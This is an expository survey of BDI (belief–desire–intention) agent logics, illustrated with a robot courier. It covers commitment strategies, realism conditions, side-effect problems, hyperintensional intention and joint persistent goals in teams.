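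| Tree | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tree 1: left corridor open | Succeeds, parcel delivered | Fails, courier stuck |
| Belief tree 2: right corridor open | Fails, courier stuck | Succeeds, parcel delivered |
| Goal tree 1 | Succeeds, parcel delivered | Cut off |
| Goal tree 2 | Cut off | Succeeds, parcel delivered |

Here the intention trees are the same as the goal trees. If there were two good routes to room B, a goal tree could contain both, while the intention tree would contain only the one the courier had chosen.

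The language has two operators for paths, which correspond to E and A, and several for events. At a moment t in a tree w:

- *optional* φ is true if φ holds along at least one path of w that starts at t.
- *inevitable* φ is true if φ holds along every such path.
- *succeeded*(e) is true if the step that led to t was a successful performance of event e, and *failed*(e) is true if it was a failed one.
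- *done*(e) means *succeeded*(e) ∨ *failed*(e).
- *does*(e) means *inevitable* X *done*(e), so that e comes next on every path.
- BEL p is true if p is true at t in every tree that the belief relation reaches from w at t. GOAL and INTEND work the same way with their own relations.

Failing to do something is different from not doing it. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a thief whose failed attempt to rob a bank has quite different consequences from never having tried.

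In the courier's model, BEL(*optional* F *delivered*) is true, because each belief tree contains a path to delivery. BEL(*inevitable* F *delivered*) is false, because each tree also contains a path on which the courier gets stuck. The goal trees contain only successful paths, so GOAL(*inevitable* F *delivered*) is true, and so is INTEND(*inevitable* F *delivered*). But INTEND(*does*(goleft)) is false, because the courier goes right in the second intention tree. The courier intends the delivery without intending either turn, and has to find out which corridor is open before it can act sensibly.

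### Kinds of realism

A rational agent should not adopt goals that it believes it cannot achieve. Rao and Georgeff therefore require that, for every tree the belief relation reaches, the goal relation reaches at least one sub-tree, formed by cutting off branches and leaving everything else unchanged. They call this condition strong realism. Similarly, every tree the goal relation reaches must have a sub-tree that the intention relation reaches.

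Suppose the courier has the goal *optional* F *delivered*, and take any of its belief trees. This tree contains a goal tree, and the goal tree contains a path to delivery. Cutting branches cannot add a path, so the belief tree contains that path too. The same holds for every belief tree, so BEL(*optional* F *delivered*) is true. In general,

GOAL α → BEL α

holds for what Rao and Georgeff call O-formulas, which do not assert that anything is inevitable. It fails for other formulas because cutting branches can make something inevitable that was not inevitable before. The goal relation may also reach trees that lie inside no belief tree, and this extra freedom is how the logic avoids forcing agents to intend side effects.

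Although this principle looks like the reverse of Cohen and Levesque's BEL p → GOAL p, it covers only O-formulas, and Cohen and Levesque have no formulas about options. If both principles covered every formula, goals and beliefs would be the same thing. Meyer and colleagues explain that Cohen and Levesque's agent envisages several futures although real time is linear, whereas for Rao and Georgeff time itself branches.

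One model can satisfy both principles. Suppose the courier knows that the left corridor is open but is unsure whether turning right is still possible. Its belief relation reaches belief tree 1 and the sub-tree with only the left branch. Its goal relation reaches only that sub-tree. Anything true in both belief trees is true in the sub-tree, so BEL p implies GOAL p. Each belief tree contains the sub-tree, so GOAL α implies BEL α for O-formulas. Yet the courier has the goal that delivery be inevitable and does not believe that it is.

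Strong realism and Cohen and Levesque's theory do differ in how much doubt they allow an agent with a goal. Suppose the courier suspects that the gatekeeper has broken its rule and closed both corridors. The courier then has a third belief tree, which has no path to delivery, so under strong realism it cannot have the goal of delivering the parcel. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory it can, because they require only that the agent believe each of its chosen worlds is possible.

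Strong realism also prevents an agent from intending the outcome of a sensible gamble. Suppose the courier cannot look down the corridors but thinks that the left one is open with probability 0.7. A courier that wants the best chance of delivery goes left. If it intends to go left, it does so in every intention tree, including one inside belief tree 2, where it gets stuck. It therefore does not intend that delivery be inevitable, or even optional, although it takes the risk in order to deliver the parcel. Creel's strong intentions had a similar flaw.

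Weak realism, which Rao and Georgeff also studied in 1991, requires only that an agent not believe that the opposite of its goal is inevitable. The goal and intention relations can then exclude the trees in which the gatekeeper has spoiled everything, which resolves both cases. This is the better condition for an agent that works under uncertainty.

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of axioms to the designer. They compare the sets of worlds that the belief, desire and intention relations reach, and the shapes of the trees, to obtain twelve BDI systems. Realism, strong realism and weak realism characterize three of these. They see no need for a single correct axiomatization, because a designer may want different agents for different purposes. This is sensible advice about specifications, but it means that the logic alone is not a theory of rational agency, which would also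 need an argument that a particular set of axioms is the rational one.

### The eight axioms

In the 1991 system, belief satisfies KD45, but goals and intentions satisfy only K and D. Rao and Georgeff add eight axioms to connect the three attitudes.

| Name | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–goal compatibility | GOAL α → BEL α | The agent believes that it has the options it has as goals. |
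| Goal–intention compatibility | INTEND α → GOAL α | The options it intends are also its goals. |
| Intention to action | INTEND(*does*(e)) → *does*(e) | If it intends a basic act as its next step, it does it. |
| Beliefs about intentions | INTEND p → BEL INTEND p | It believes that it has the intentions it has. |
| Beliefs about goals | GOAL p → BEL GOAL p | It believes that it has the goals it has. |
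| Goals about intentions | INTEND p → GOAL INTEND p | It has the goal of having the intentions it has. |
| Awareness of events | *done*(e) → BEL *done*(e) | It notices every basic event. |
| No infinite deferral | INTEND p → *inevitable* F ¬INTEND p | It eventually gives up every intention. |

The first two hold only for O-formulas α. The awareness axiom allows the courier to be wrong about whether a move succeeded, but not about whether it made the move. If the model also includes the gatekeeper's moves, the courier notices those too, which is a strong assumption for a robot that cannot see round corners.

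Meyer and colleagues object that the axiom leading from intention to action is rather strict, since an agent may prefer to postpone an intention. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the axiom covers only intentions about the very next step, such as INTEND(*does*(goleft)). A courier that intends to turn left later has a different intention, INTEND(*inevitable* F *done*(goleft)), to which the axiom does not apply. The axiom also allows for failure, since a failed attempt counts as having done the act. But it does rule out a courier that intends to go left next and loses power before it can try.

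A more serious difficulty appears when we combine the axiom with the one about beliefs about intentions:

1. Suppose the courier intends *does*(goleft).
2. It then believes that it intends *does*(goleft).
3. The intention-to-action axiom is part of the logic, so the agent believes it as well.
4. By axiom K, the courier believes *does*(goleft).

Since *does*(goleft) means that every path begins with going left, the courier believes that it has no other option, and the intention-to-action axiom implies that it in fact has none. When the courier settles on left, the option of turning right disappears from the actual tree and from all the belief trees, although the trees were supposed to show what the courier *could* do. This happens because the logic cannot mark which branch the courier will take, so "it will go left" has to mean "it can only go left".

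The last axiom, which rules out infinite deferral, also needs repair. Rao and Georgeff let the agent intend every logical truth, as possible-worlds semantics requires, so the courier always intends that the parcel be delivered or not delivered. The axiom requires the courier to stop intending this at some point, which is impossible, so no model can satisfy the unrestricted axiom. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could restrict it to formulas about actions, so that agents can keep intending to leave something as it is. Some restriction is necessary, and it must exclude logical truths.

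### Three strategies of commitment

Rao and Georgeff define three types of agent by the conditions under which each may give up an intention. Their formulas use a weak form of "until". For p W q to be true, p must hold until q does, but q need not ever happen, and in that case p holds forever. (They write U for this, but the U introduced earlier requires q to happen.) Let J stand for INTEND(*inevitable* F p), the intention that p inevitably come about. The three strategies are:

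- Blind: J → *inevitable*(J W BEL p)
- Single-minded: J → *inevitable*(J W (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL *optional* F p))
- Open-minded: J → *inevitable*(J W (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL *optional* F p))

A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when success is no longer its goal. An agent can mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff find it particularly interesting to combine open-mindedness about ends with single-mindedness about means. Such an agent can change its goals, but does not reconsider a means once it has committed to it.

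The table applies only these three formulas to a courier that intends to deliver the parcel, comes to believe that room B is permanently sealed, and later loses the goal.

| Moment | What changes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The courier adopts the intention. | Committed | Committed | Committed |
| 1 | Nothing | Committed | Committed | Committed |
| 2 | It comes to believe that room B is sealed for good. | Committed | Free to drop it | Committed |
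| 3 | It loses the goal. | Committed | Free to drop it | Free to drop it |
| Later | It never believes that the parcel has arrived. | Committed forever | Free to drop it | Free to drop it |

On these formulas alone, the open-minded courier is more stubborn at moment 2 than the single-minded one, although Rao and Georgeff present open-mindedness as the more relaxed strategy. The compatibility axioms resolve this discrepancy. If the courier intends delivery to be inevitable, it also intends it to be optional, so it has the goal *optional* F *delivered* and believes that delivery is an option. A courier that stops believing this must give up the goal and the intention at once, so both couriers drop the delivery at moment 2. The open-minded courier is still more flexible because it can give up the goal of a delivery that it thinks possible, whereas the single-minded courier must keep the goal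 as long as it keeps the intention.

For the blind courier, moment 2 is inconsistent with the axioms. The courier must keep its intention until it believes that the parcel has arrived, and it cannot keep the intention without believing that delivery is an option. So it can never believe that room B is sealed, whatever its sensors report. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. Such an agent is a poor model for a robot, but it is the simplest case to use in a proof.

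### Why the intention has to end

Blind commitment alone does not guarantee any result, since a courier that keeps its intention forever satisfies the formula. The axiom against infinite deferral excludes this possibility, and Rao and Georgeff use it to prove that a blind agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded:

J → *inevitable* F BEL p.

1. Suppose that J is true now, and take any path into the future.
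2. By blind commitment, either the agent believes p at some moment on this path, or J remains true forever.
3. By the axiom against infinite deferral, J is false at some moment on this path, so it does not remain true forever.
4. The agent therefore believes p at some moment on this path. Since the path was arbitrary, this is inevitable.

A single-minded agent reaches the same result if it keeps believing that success is an option until it believes that it has succeeded. An open-minded agent reaches it if it keeps the goal until it believes that it has succeeded. If the agent is also "competent", meaning that all its beliefs are true, p itself inevitably comes about.

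Singh objected that in Cohen and Levesque's version of this result, the agent succeeds without having to do anything. The same objection applies here. If room B is sealed, the blind courier must end up believing it has delivered a parcel it is still carrying. If the courier is also competent, the axioms do not allow it to intend the delivery at all. Rao and Georgeff see part of the problem, noting that the proof never uses the axiom that leads from intention to action, and that an agent cannot control whether it continues to believe success is an option.

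They therefore prove further that a single-minded agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded if it performs an intended basic act at every moment and does not forget, after such an act, what it believed the act would leave open. They consider the assumption about beliefs reasonable in a world without surprises. But the intended acts need not have anything to do with the goal. A courier could drive laps around the entrance hall, intend every lap, and believe after each one that it could still deliver the parcel. It would meet both conditions, so by the theorem it would eventually believe that the parcel had arrived. Only the axiom against infinite deferral rules out its circling forever, and it does so by assumption.

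### Little Nell

In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a problem about a girl, Little Nell, who is in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her. He is confident that his plan will work, so he believes she will be safe. He then concludes that she doesn't need saving, and drops his intention.

Meyer and colleagues argue that the mistake arises easily in linear time, where there is only one future and Nell is apparently safe in it. In branching time, the rescuer can believe that there is *a way* for her to be safe, BEL(*optional* F *safe*), without believing that she will be safe on every branch. They express his bad reasoning as a commitment formula that releases him from his intention as soon as he believes she can be safe, and note that this formula is not valid in Rao and Georgeff's logic. A single-minded rescuer keeps his intention because he believes she can be saved.

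Branching time makes the logic more expressive, because "I can save her" and "she will be saved" are now different sentences. However, it does not solve the whole problem, since some rescuers still believe both. One example is a rescuer who is blindly committed and competent. It is a theorem of the logic that whatever such an agent intends in this way inevitably comes about. He believes this theorem, as he believes everything provable, and he believes that he has the intention, so he also believes that Nell will be safe on every branch.

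He still does not abandon her, because a blind agent may drop its intention only when it believes she is safe *now*. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals have a similar condition in linear time. Meyer and colleagues claim only that linear time leads to trouble if one is not very careful. Rao and Georgeff add that the rescuer's confidence is usually conditional. He believes he will succeed if he acts as he intends and keeps his beliefs, and sees that he may fail otherwise.

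### Bold and cautious agents

These logics do not represent the time that thinking takes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied the effect of this delay in a simulation. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a testbed for agents in changing environments, in which an agent moves across a grid and earns points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. The world keeps changing while the agent plans.

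They varied how often the agent reconsidered its plan and how fast the world changed relative to the agent. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the share of the available points that the agent scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared nearby.

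The experiment supports Bratman's claim that stable plans benefit agents with limited time, and shows that the right amount of stability depends on the environment. We cannot conclude from it whether to build blind, single-minded or open-minded agents, because boldness concerns when an agent reconsiders, whereas Rao and Georgeff's strategies concern the grounds on which it may drop an intention. A bold agent can be single-minded if it drops hopeless intentions but looks for them only at the end of each plan. It is also possible for a cautious agent to be blind, though it would then spend its time on deliberation that can never change its mind. The figures also depend on how long planning takes. If planning took no time, a cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering at every step.

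Rao and Georgeff conclude that an agent can do better by reconsidering its plans only when something significant changes, provided it detects such changes immediately, than by reconsidering at every step, which takes too much computation, or carrying out every plan to the end, which is too risky. They describe a program that sequences aircraft at Sydney airport in this way. It keeps to a landing sequence until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. It does not recalculate when the wind changes if the aircraft can still meet their times, although classical decision theory would call for it to.

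### Axiomatizations and decision procedures

*Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1998) gives sound and complete axiomatizations for a family of propositional BDI logics, which have no quantifiers over individuals. Rao and Georgeff had not tried to prove completeness for their 1991 axioms. The 1998 paper also tests whether a formula is satisfiable using tableaux, which break the formula into simpler parts in an attempt to build a model of it. If every attempt runs into a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. In theory, this testing is no harder than for the underlying temporal logic without the attitudes.

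Two years later Schild proved that the propositional logic can be translated into a standard logic of concurrent programs, Dexter Kozen's μ-calculus. Such a translation treats each pair of a tree and a moment as one state of a machine. A step in time is one kind of arrow between states, and the belief, goal and intention relations are three more. The μ-calculus describes labelled arrows and has an operator for repetition, which lets us define *optional* F p as the narrowest condition that holds in a state if p is true there or if the condition itself holds in some next state.

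Schild used the translation to axiomatize the full version of the logic, which is based on CTL*, a more expressive relative of CTL. The μ-calculus is strictly more expressive than this BDI logic, but its satisfiability problem is easier. Testing satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case for the μ-calculus, as it does for CTL, but doubly exponential time for CTL*. The translation must therefore sometimes make formulas much longer.

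The result suggests that agents do not need a new kind of mathematics. Formally, an intention is another labelled arrow, and the conditions connecting it to the other arrows make it an intention. The μ-calculus can express many of these conditions, but it provides no basis for choosing between strong and weak realism.

Model checking proved harder with the attitudes than without them. An early algorithm by Rao and Georgeff ran in polynomial time, but only for trees with finitely many moments, a serious restriction for programs meant to run forever. *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) removed this restriction. In its approach, the designer describes each world as a finite machine and uses another finite machine to specify which worlds the agent considers possible after which events. In the paper's example, a robot fetches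 beer and answers the door. It starts with four belief worlds, one for each combination of beer or no beer and visitor or no visitor. When it returns from the refrigerator without a beer, only the two worlds without beer remain.

La Torre and Parlato proved that model checking in this setting is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Model checking for CTL* is PSPACE-complete even without attitudes, but for CTL without attitudes it takes only polynomial time. Their algorithm for CTL with attitudes takes time exponential in the number of worlds because it must track the state of every world at once.

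## Side effects that an agent does not intend (from 1990)

In the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, INTEND depends on which worlds an accessibility relation reaches, so agents tend to intend too much. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt, but does not intend the pain. Cohen and Levesque claimed in 1990 that their theory shows how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. Later authors disputed this and proposed other solutions.

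Whether someone intends a result or merely expects it affects what she does. On Bratman's account, a dental patient who intended the pain of a filling would look for ways to ensure it, reject an anaesthetic as incompatible with her plans, and try again if the first filling did not hurt. Rao and Georgeff point out that a patient who merely expects the pain can use that belief in deciding to take along a strong painkiller. In the same way, a robot courier that intended, rather than merely expected, to drain its battery would have to refuse a recharge on the way.

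### Three closure principles

INTEND is closed under a kind of consequence if an agent that intends p must also intend whatever follows from p in that way. Three kinds are important here:

- *Believed consequence:* (INTEND p ∧ BEL G(p → q)) → INTEND q. If the agent intends p and believes that p always brings q, it intends q.
- *Permanently believed consequence:* (INTEND p ∧ G BEL G(p → q)) → INTEND q. This is the same, except that the agent must also never stop believing that p always brings q.
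- *Logical consequence:* if ⊢ p → q, then ⊢ INTEND p → INTEND q.

In branching time, G becomes "inevitably always". Each principle implies the one below it, because a permanent belief is also a present belief and agents in these logics always believe every logical truth. A logic can therefore avoid the first principle and still satisfy the other two.

The dentist example is a counterexample to the first two principles, and a small change makes it a counterexample to the third. "I see a dentist" logically implies "there are dentists", but someone who intends to see a dentist does not intend that there be dentists. Closure under logical consequence is defensible as an idealisation of belief but not of intention, because even a perfect reasoner, who sees every consequence of her plan, does not intend them all.

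A standard possible-worlds operator nevertheless has to obey the third principle:

1. Suppose that p → q is a logical truth. It is then true in every world of every model.
2. Suppose that INTEND p is true at w. Then p is true in every world that the intention relation reaches from w.
3. In each of these worlds both p and p → q are true, so q is true as well.
4. Hence INTEND q is true at w.

The argument makes no assumption about the intention relation, so no form of realism can block it. But if the agent only believes that p → q, the implication need only be true in the worlds that the belief relation reaches, so the argument works if the intention relation reaches no other worlds.

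However, a rational agent must intend some of the believed consequences of what she intends. The patient also believes that she will get a filling only if she goes to the dentist, so she would be irrational to intend the filling without intending to go. A good theory has to treat this belief differently from the belief about pain, because going to the dentist is a necessary means and the pain is a side effect. But the two beliefs have the same form, BEL G(*filled* → *visit*) and BEL G(*filled* → *pain*).

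### Changing beliefs and painless worlds

Cohen and Levesque avoid the first principle by requiring intentions to persist. Their patient believes that fillings hurt, so every world she chooses contains pain, and the pain is an achievement goal. But she may later hear about an anaesthetic that works. She can then drop the goal of pain without believing that she has been in pain or that she never will be. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

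Rao and Georgeff object that this solution works only if the patient's belief changes. If she always believes that the filling will hurt, she has to intend the pain. This is not quite right, because she might come to believe that nobody can fill the tooth. She would then drop both goals while still thinking that she may be in pain someday, so again the pain would not have been a persistent goal. But the objection does apply to the ordinary patient, who keeps her belief, feels no pain beforehand and gets her filling. She has the goal of pain until she believes it has been achieved, which makes it persistent. The same problem arises with the logical consequences of a goal, since the agent never stops believing that they follow. The solution also makes whether she intends the pain today depend on what she will learn next week, which is hard to accept.

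Rao and Georgeff's own solution relies on their sub-tree condition allowing the intention relation to also reach trees that lie inside no belief tree. The filling can be painless in one of these trees. The patient then intends that she inevitably get the filling without intending that she inevitably be in pain, even if she always believes that fillings hurt. Both principles about belief therefore fail, as they should. She still intends the logical consequences of what she intends, because INTEND remains a standard operator.

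The extra tree is hard to interpret, since the patient thinks a painless filling is impossible. Rao and Georgeff also prove only that a model *may* contain such a tree. It may also contain a tree with a filling and no visit to the dentist, and then the patient does not intend the necessary means. So the logic correctly allows the patient not to intend the pain, but it doesn't explain why this is correct.

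There is also a conflict with another of Bratman's principles, the asymmetry thesis. It holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend something without believing one will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) argue that how a logic models this thesis determines whether it can handle side effects. They find that Cohen and Levesque model some aspects of the thesis faithfully but do not solve all the side-effect problems, while their own logic solves them all but captures only a weak form of the thesis. If every chosen world must be one the agent believes possible, the agent's goals fit its beliefs closely but also include every side effect it expects.

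### Listing the intentions

In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) replaced the standard operator with a graph of scenarios that explicitly represents an agent's intentions. The scenario for p is the set of all worlds in which p is true, and the agent intends p if this exact set is in the graph. Arrows connect means to ends, so the patient's graph might lead from the visit to the filling and from the filling to healthy teeth. Pain does not appear in the graph because it serves none of her ends, but it would appear if she were a volunteer in a study of pain.

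All three closure principles fail here, because neither a belief nor a logical truth adds anything to the graph. This account is more informative than the painless tree because it identifies a side effect as a result that is not part of the agent's plan. The arrows do not by themselves require the patient to include every necessary means, but they allow that requirement to be stated separately.

Neighbourhood semantics is similar but has no arrows. Each world comes with a list of sets of worlds, and the agent intends p if the set of p-worlds is on the list. If p implies q, the set of q-worlds contains the set of p-worlds, but the larger set need not be on the list. The logician Brian Chellas presented models of this kind in a 1980 textbook. Rao and Georgeff mentioned them as a partial remedy for logical omniscience but kept the traditional semantics. Su, Sattar and colleagues developed a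 logic of this kind for goals, intentions and desires in *A Modal Logic for Beliefs and Pro Attitudes* (2007), with a sound and complete set of axioms. They also argue that one can derive its models from probabilistic programs with utilities, so that the lists have a computational meaning.

Meyer and colleagues explain that this logic still prevents an agent from preferring ¬p while believing p. The drawback is that an agent can prefer p ∧ q without preferring p. This is plausible for desires, since a customer may want to pay and receive the goods without wanting to pay. It is much less plausible for intentions, because a customer who intends to pay and receive the goods surely intends to pay.

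Every logic that represents what an agent intends as a set of worlds has to pay this price or accept closure under logical consequence. Suppose that p logically implies q:

1. Then p and p ∧ q are true in exactly the same worlds.
2. An agent that intends p therefore also intends p ∧ q, because the two have the same set of worlds.
3. If intending p ∧ q always meant intending q, the agent would intend q.

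Konolige and Pollack face the same choice because their scenarios are also sets of worlds. A logic can avoid this choice only if it distinguishes contents that are true in exactly the same worlds. Logicians call such a logic hyperintensional.

### Equivalent contents, different intentions

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue for such a logic with three cases in which an agent knows two things are equivalent but intends only one.

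- Without treatment, a patient will certainly lose his teeth, and treatment reduces the risk to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
- In a certain monarchy, the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen intends to pay her taxes but does not intend that the monarch spend them on ceremonies.
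- A clerk has 48 train tickets, one for each hour of the day from each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for that train, but has no intention about the platform or the time.

Their theory builds on work by the philosophers Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who in 2023 treated an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. Beddor and Goldstein represent this question, the agent's decision problem, by dividing the worlds into options. In the more refined of their two proposals, an agent can intend only what concerns the subject matter of its decision problem, so it cannot intend consequences that introduce a new subject. But they define subject matter in terms of worlds, so two basic sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same subject matter. If "the taxes are paid" and "the paid taxes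 go to ceremonies" are basic sentences, the citizen must intend both or neither.

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as objects in their own right, which one can combine into larger problems. Each basic sentence comes with the set of problems it helps to solve, and a sentence that helps to solve a problem also helps to solve any larger problem containing it. The definition of intention then has two parts:

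INTEND p is true at a world w if and only if p both holds in every world that the intention relation reaches from w and helps to solve the problem the agent is working on at w.

The sentence ¬p helps solve the same problems as p, because both answer the question of whether p is true. The rules imply that a compound sentence is relevant to a problem exactly when all its basic sentences are.

A model with a single world is enough to represent the tax case. In this world the citizen pays her taxes and the monarch holds the ceremonies, and the intention relation links the world to itself. "The taxes are paid" helps to solve the problem of what to do about the tax bill, while "the paid taxes go to ceremonies" helps to solve the problem of how to spend public money. The citizen is working only on the first problem, so she intends to pay but does not intend the ceremonies.

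The logic has five axioms for intention, which together with the usual axioms for necessity are sound and complete. In the table, □p means that p is true in every world of the model, and ⊤ is a sentence that is true everywhere and contains no basic sentences. REL p means that p is relevant to the agent's problem, and is short for INTEND applied to a tautology that contains every basic sentence in p.

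| Axiom | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| INTEND ⊤ | The agent always has a trivial intention. |
| INTEND p → REL p | It intends only what is relevant to its problem. |
| INTEND p → ¬INTEND ¬p | It does not intend both p and not-p. |
| (INTEND p ∧ INTEND q) ↔ INTEND(p ∧ q) | It intends two things separately if and only if it intends them together. |
| □(p → q) → ((INTEND p ∧ REL q) → INTEND q) | It intends the necessary consequences of its intentions that are relevant to its problem. |

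The dentist example no longer requires a world in which the patient feels no pain. Pain occurs in every world she is aiming at, but she does not intend it because it is irrelevant to the problem of how to get the tooth treated. The visit is relevant, so by the last axiom she intends it if it is necessary for the filling. The logic can therefore separate means from side effects, which the principles about belief cannot do.

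It is less clear what makes a sentence relevant. Khaitovich and Özgün appeal to control. In their view, an agent can intend only what it believes it controls, and the citizen does not control what the monarch does with her money. But the clerk does control the departure time on the ticket, since he could have taken another ticket from the pile. He isn't interested in the time, and they themselves call it irrelevant to his problem. The clerk's case also depends on treating the train's number as a basic sentence. If a designer defined the train as "platform 2 and 13:00", the fourth axiom would make the clerk intend both.

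A harder case is a patient who wonders whether the filling is worth the pain. If this makes the pain part of her decision problem, the last axiom implies that she intends the pain when she chooses a filling that is bound to hurt. Yet people often weigh a harm and accept it without intending it. Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that the pain isn't relevant because she has no control over it once she has chosen the filling. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the logic, because the designer decides which sentences are relevant.

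They reject an alternative in which agents can intend only what they are aware of, arguing that people are often aware of side effects they do not intend. Their own logic has much the same form, but it uses a list of relevant sentences instead of a list of sentences the agent is aware of. Their improvement is in how the list is interpreted.

The next table shows when each theory requires an agent that intends p to also intend q. The last column covers the case where p and q are logically equivalent.

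| Theory | Believed consequence | Permanently believed consequence | Logical consequence | Logical equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | Not if the belief may change | When the plan succeeds and q is believed false until then | When the plan succeeds and q is believed false until then | Always |
| Rao and Georgeff | Not required | Not required | Always | Always |
| Konolige and Pollack | Not required | Not required | Not required | Always |
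| Su and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Not required | Always |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | Only if q is relevant | Only if q is relevant | Only if q is relevant | Only if q is relevant |

### Intending two things together

Half of the fourth axiom, the principle of agglomeration, is still controversial. Under this principle, an agent that intends p and intends q also intends p ∧ q. Every standard possible-worlds operator satisfies it, because if p and q are each true in all accessible worlds, so is p ∧ q. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals do not satisfy it, since a courier can have the goal of being in room A later and the goal of being in room B later without having the goal of being in both at once.

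Agglomeration helps explain why Bratman cannot rationally intend both to play basketball and to finish his paper when he knows he cannot do both. If he intended each, he would intend the combination, which he believes impossible. In 1996 the philosopher Steven Sverdlik objected that the principle leads to a single compound intention covering everything a person plans to do. Jing Zhu defended agglomeration against such objections in 2010, and Khaitovich and Özgün adopt it while acknowledging the dispute.

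A logic can rule out Bratman's combination without agglomeration by requiring the agent to consider possible at least one world in which it carries out all its intentions. This makes the intentions consistent as a group but does not add a compound intention. It seems to be enough for the role Bratman gives to intentions in filtering options, since a filter only has to check whether a new option fits with existing plans.

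## Joint commitments and the meaning of messages (from 1990)

The theories so far concern one agent at a time, but some tasks need two. Suppose two couriers are carrying a long crate towards room B, one at the front and one at the rear. Each intends the delivery and knows that the other does too, but this does not make them a team. If the front courier learns from a notice that room B is sealed for good, it must give up its goal, and nothing in its intention stops it from putting down its end and leaving while the rear courier, which has not seen the notice, keeps pushing.

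Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, show that such a pair can stop acting together even if both are considerate and neither gives up. In their example, one driver leads another home. If the leader makes an odd turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to pull over, even though the leader would have stopped.

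### The joint persistent goal

With two agents x and y, BEL and GOAL need an argument for the agent, as in BEL(x, p). MB p means that x and y mutually believe p: both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end.

Joint commitment can't be defined simply by replacing belief with mutual belief in the definition of an individual persistent goal. Under that definition, two agents would share a goal until they mutually believed that it had come true or never would. But an agent that privately discovers that the goal is impossible has to drop it at once, before the two can mutually believe this, and so by the definition the pair would never have been committed.

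Levesque and colleagues therefore let the agents count on something weaker. Agent x has p as a *weak goal*, WEAK(x, p), in any of three cases:

- x does not believe p, and has the goal that p come true.
- x believes p, and has the goal that both mutually believe p.
- x believes that p will never be true, and has the goal that both mutually believe this.

The joint persistent goal, for a reason q, is then

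Agents x and y have a joint persistent goal that p, relative to q, when three conditions hold. They mutually believe that p is currently false. They mutually believe that each has the goal that p eventually be true. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false, which may never happen, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal. In symbols: JPG p = MB ¬p ∧ MB(GOAL(x, F p) ∧ GOAL(y, F p)) ∧ [MB(WEAK(x, p) ∧ WEAK(y, p)) W (MB p ∨ MB G ¬p ∨ MB ¬q)].

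In words, the agents mutually believe that p is false and that they both want it to become true. They will keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for the goal is gone.

| Moment | Two private goals | A joint persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each courier has the goal and believes that the other has it. | They mutually believe that both have the goal. |
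| 1 | The front courier learns that room B is sealed and drops the goal. | It drops the goal, but now has the goal that both mutually believe delivery impossible. |
| 2 | It may leave without a word. | It tells the rear courier. |
| 3 | The rear courier goes on pushing. | The rear courier confirms, and both are free. |

Levesque and colleagues prove that the new goal at moment 1 is persistent, provided that the front courier does not change its mind about room B. They also prove that a joint persistent goal gives each agent an individual one. Neither courier may stop merely because it suspects that the other has stopped or believes that the other is about to call the job off. Levesque and colleagues defend this rule as rational because each agent can rely on the other to tell it when the work is futile, whereas a team whose members quit at the first doubt would achieve little. The defence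 is convincing when messages arrive quickly and wasted effort does little harm.

The definition handles the reason q less well. If the front courier privately learns that nobody wants the crate, none of the three cases lets it drop the delivery or obliges it to pass on the news. Later versions closed this gap. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe 1997) sets out a version in which an agent that discovers the goal has become pointless also acquires a commitment to make this mutually believed.

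Doubt also causes a problem. If the rear courier wrongly begins to suspect that its partner has lost interest, the mutual belief about weak goals ends before any of the permitted grounds has arisen. By the 1990 definition, there was then never a joint persistent goal. The individual theory has the same flaw, in that whether a commitment exists now depends on what happens later. In Tambe's version, the last clause is something the team members currently mutually believe about the future. A later doubt would show that this belief was false, but the commitment would still have existed.

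Levesque and colleagues also assume that the agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. This is doubtful if the agents communicate over a radio that sometimes loses messages. The front courier's report may get lost, so it needs a confirmation, which may also get lost, and so on. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that no number of messages over such a channel produces common *knowledge*. Mutual belief is easier to reach because it can be mistaken. One spoken sentence is enough to produce it if both couriers assume that a sentence spoken two metres away gets heard, and that the other assumes this too.

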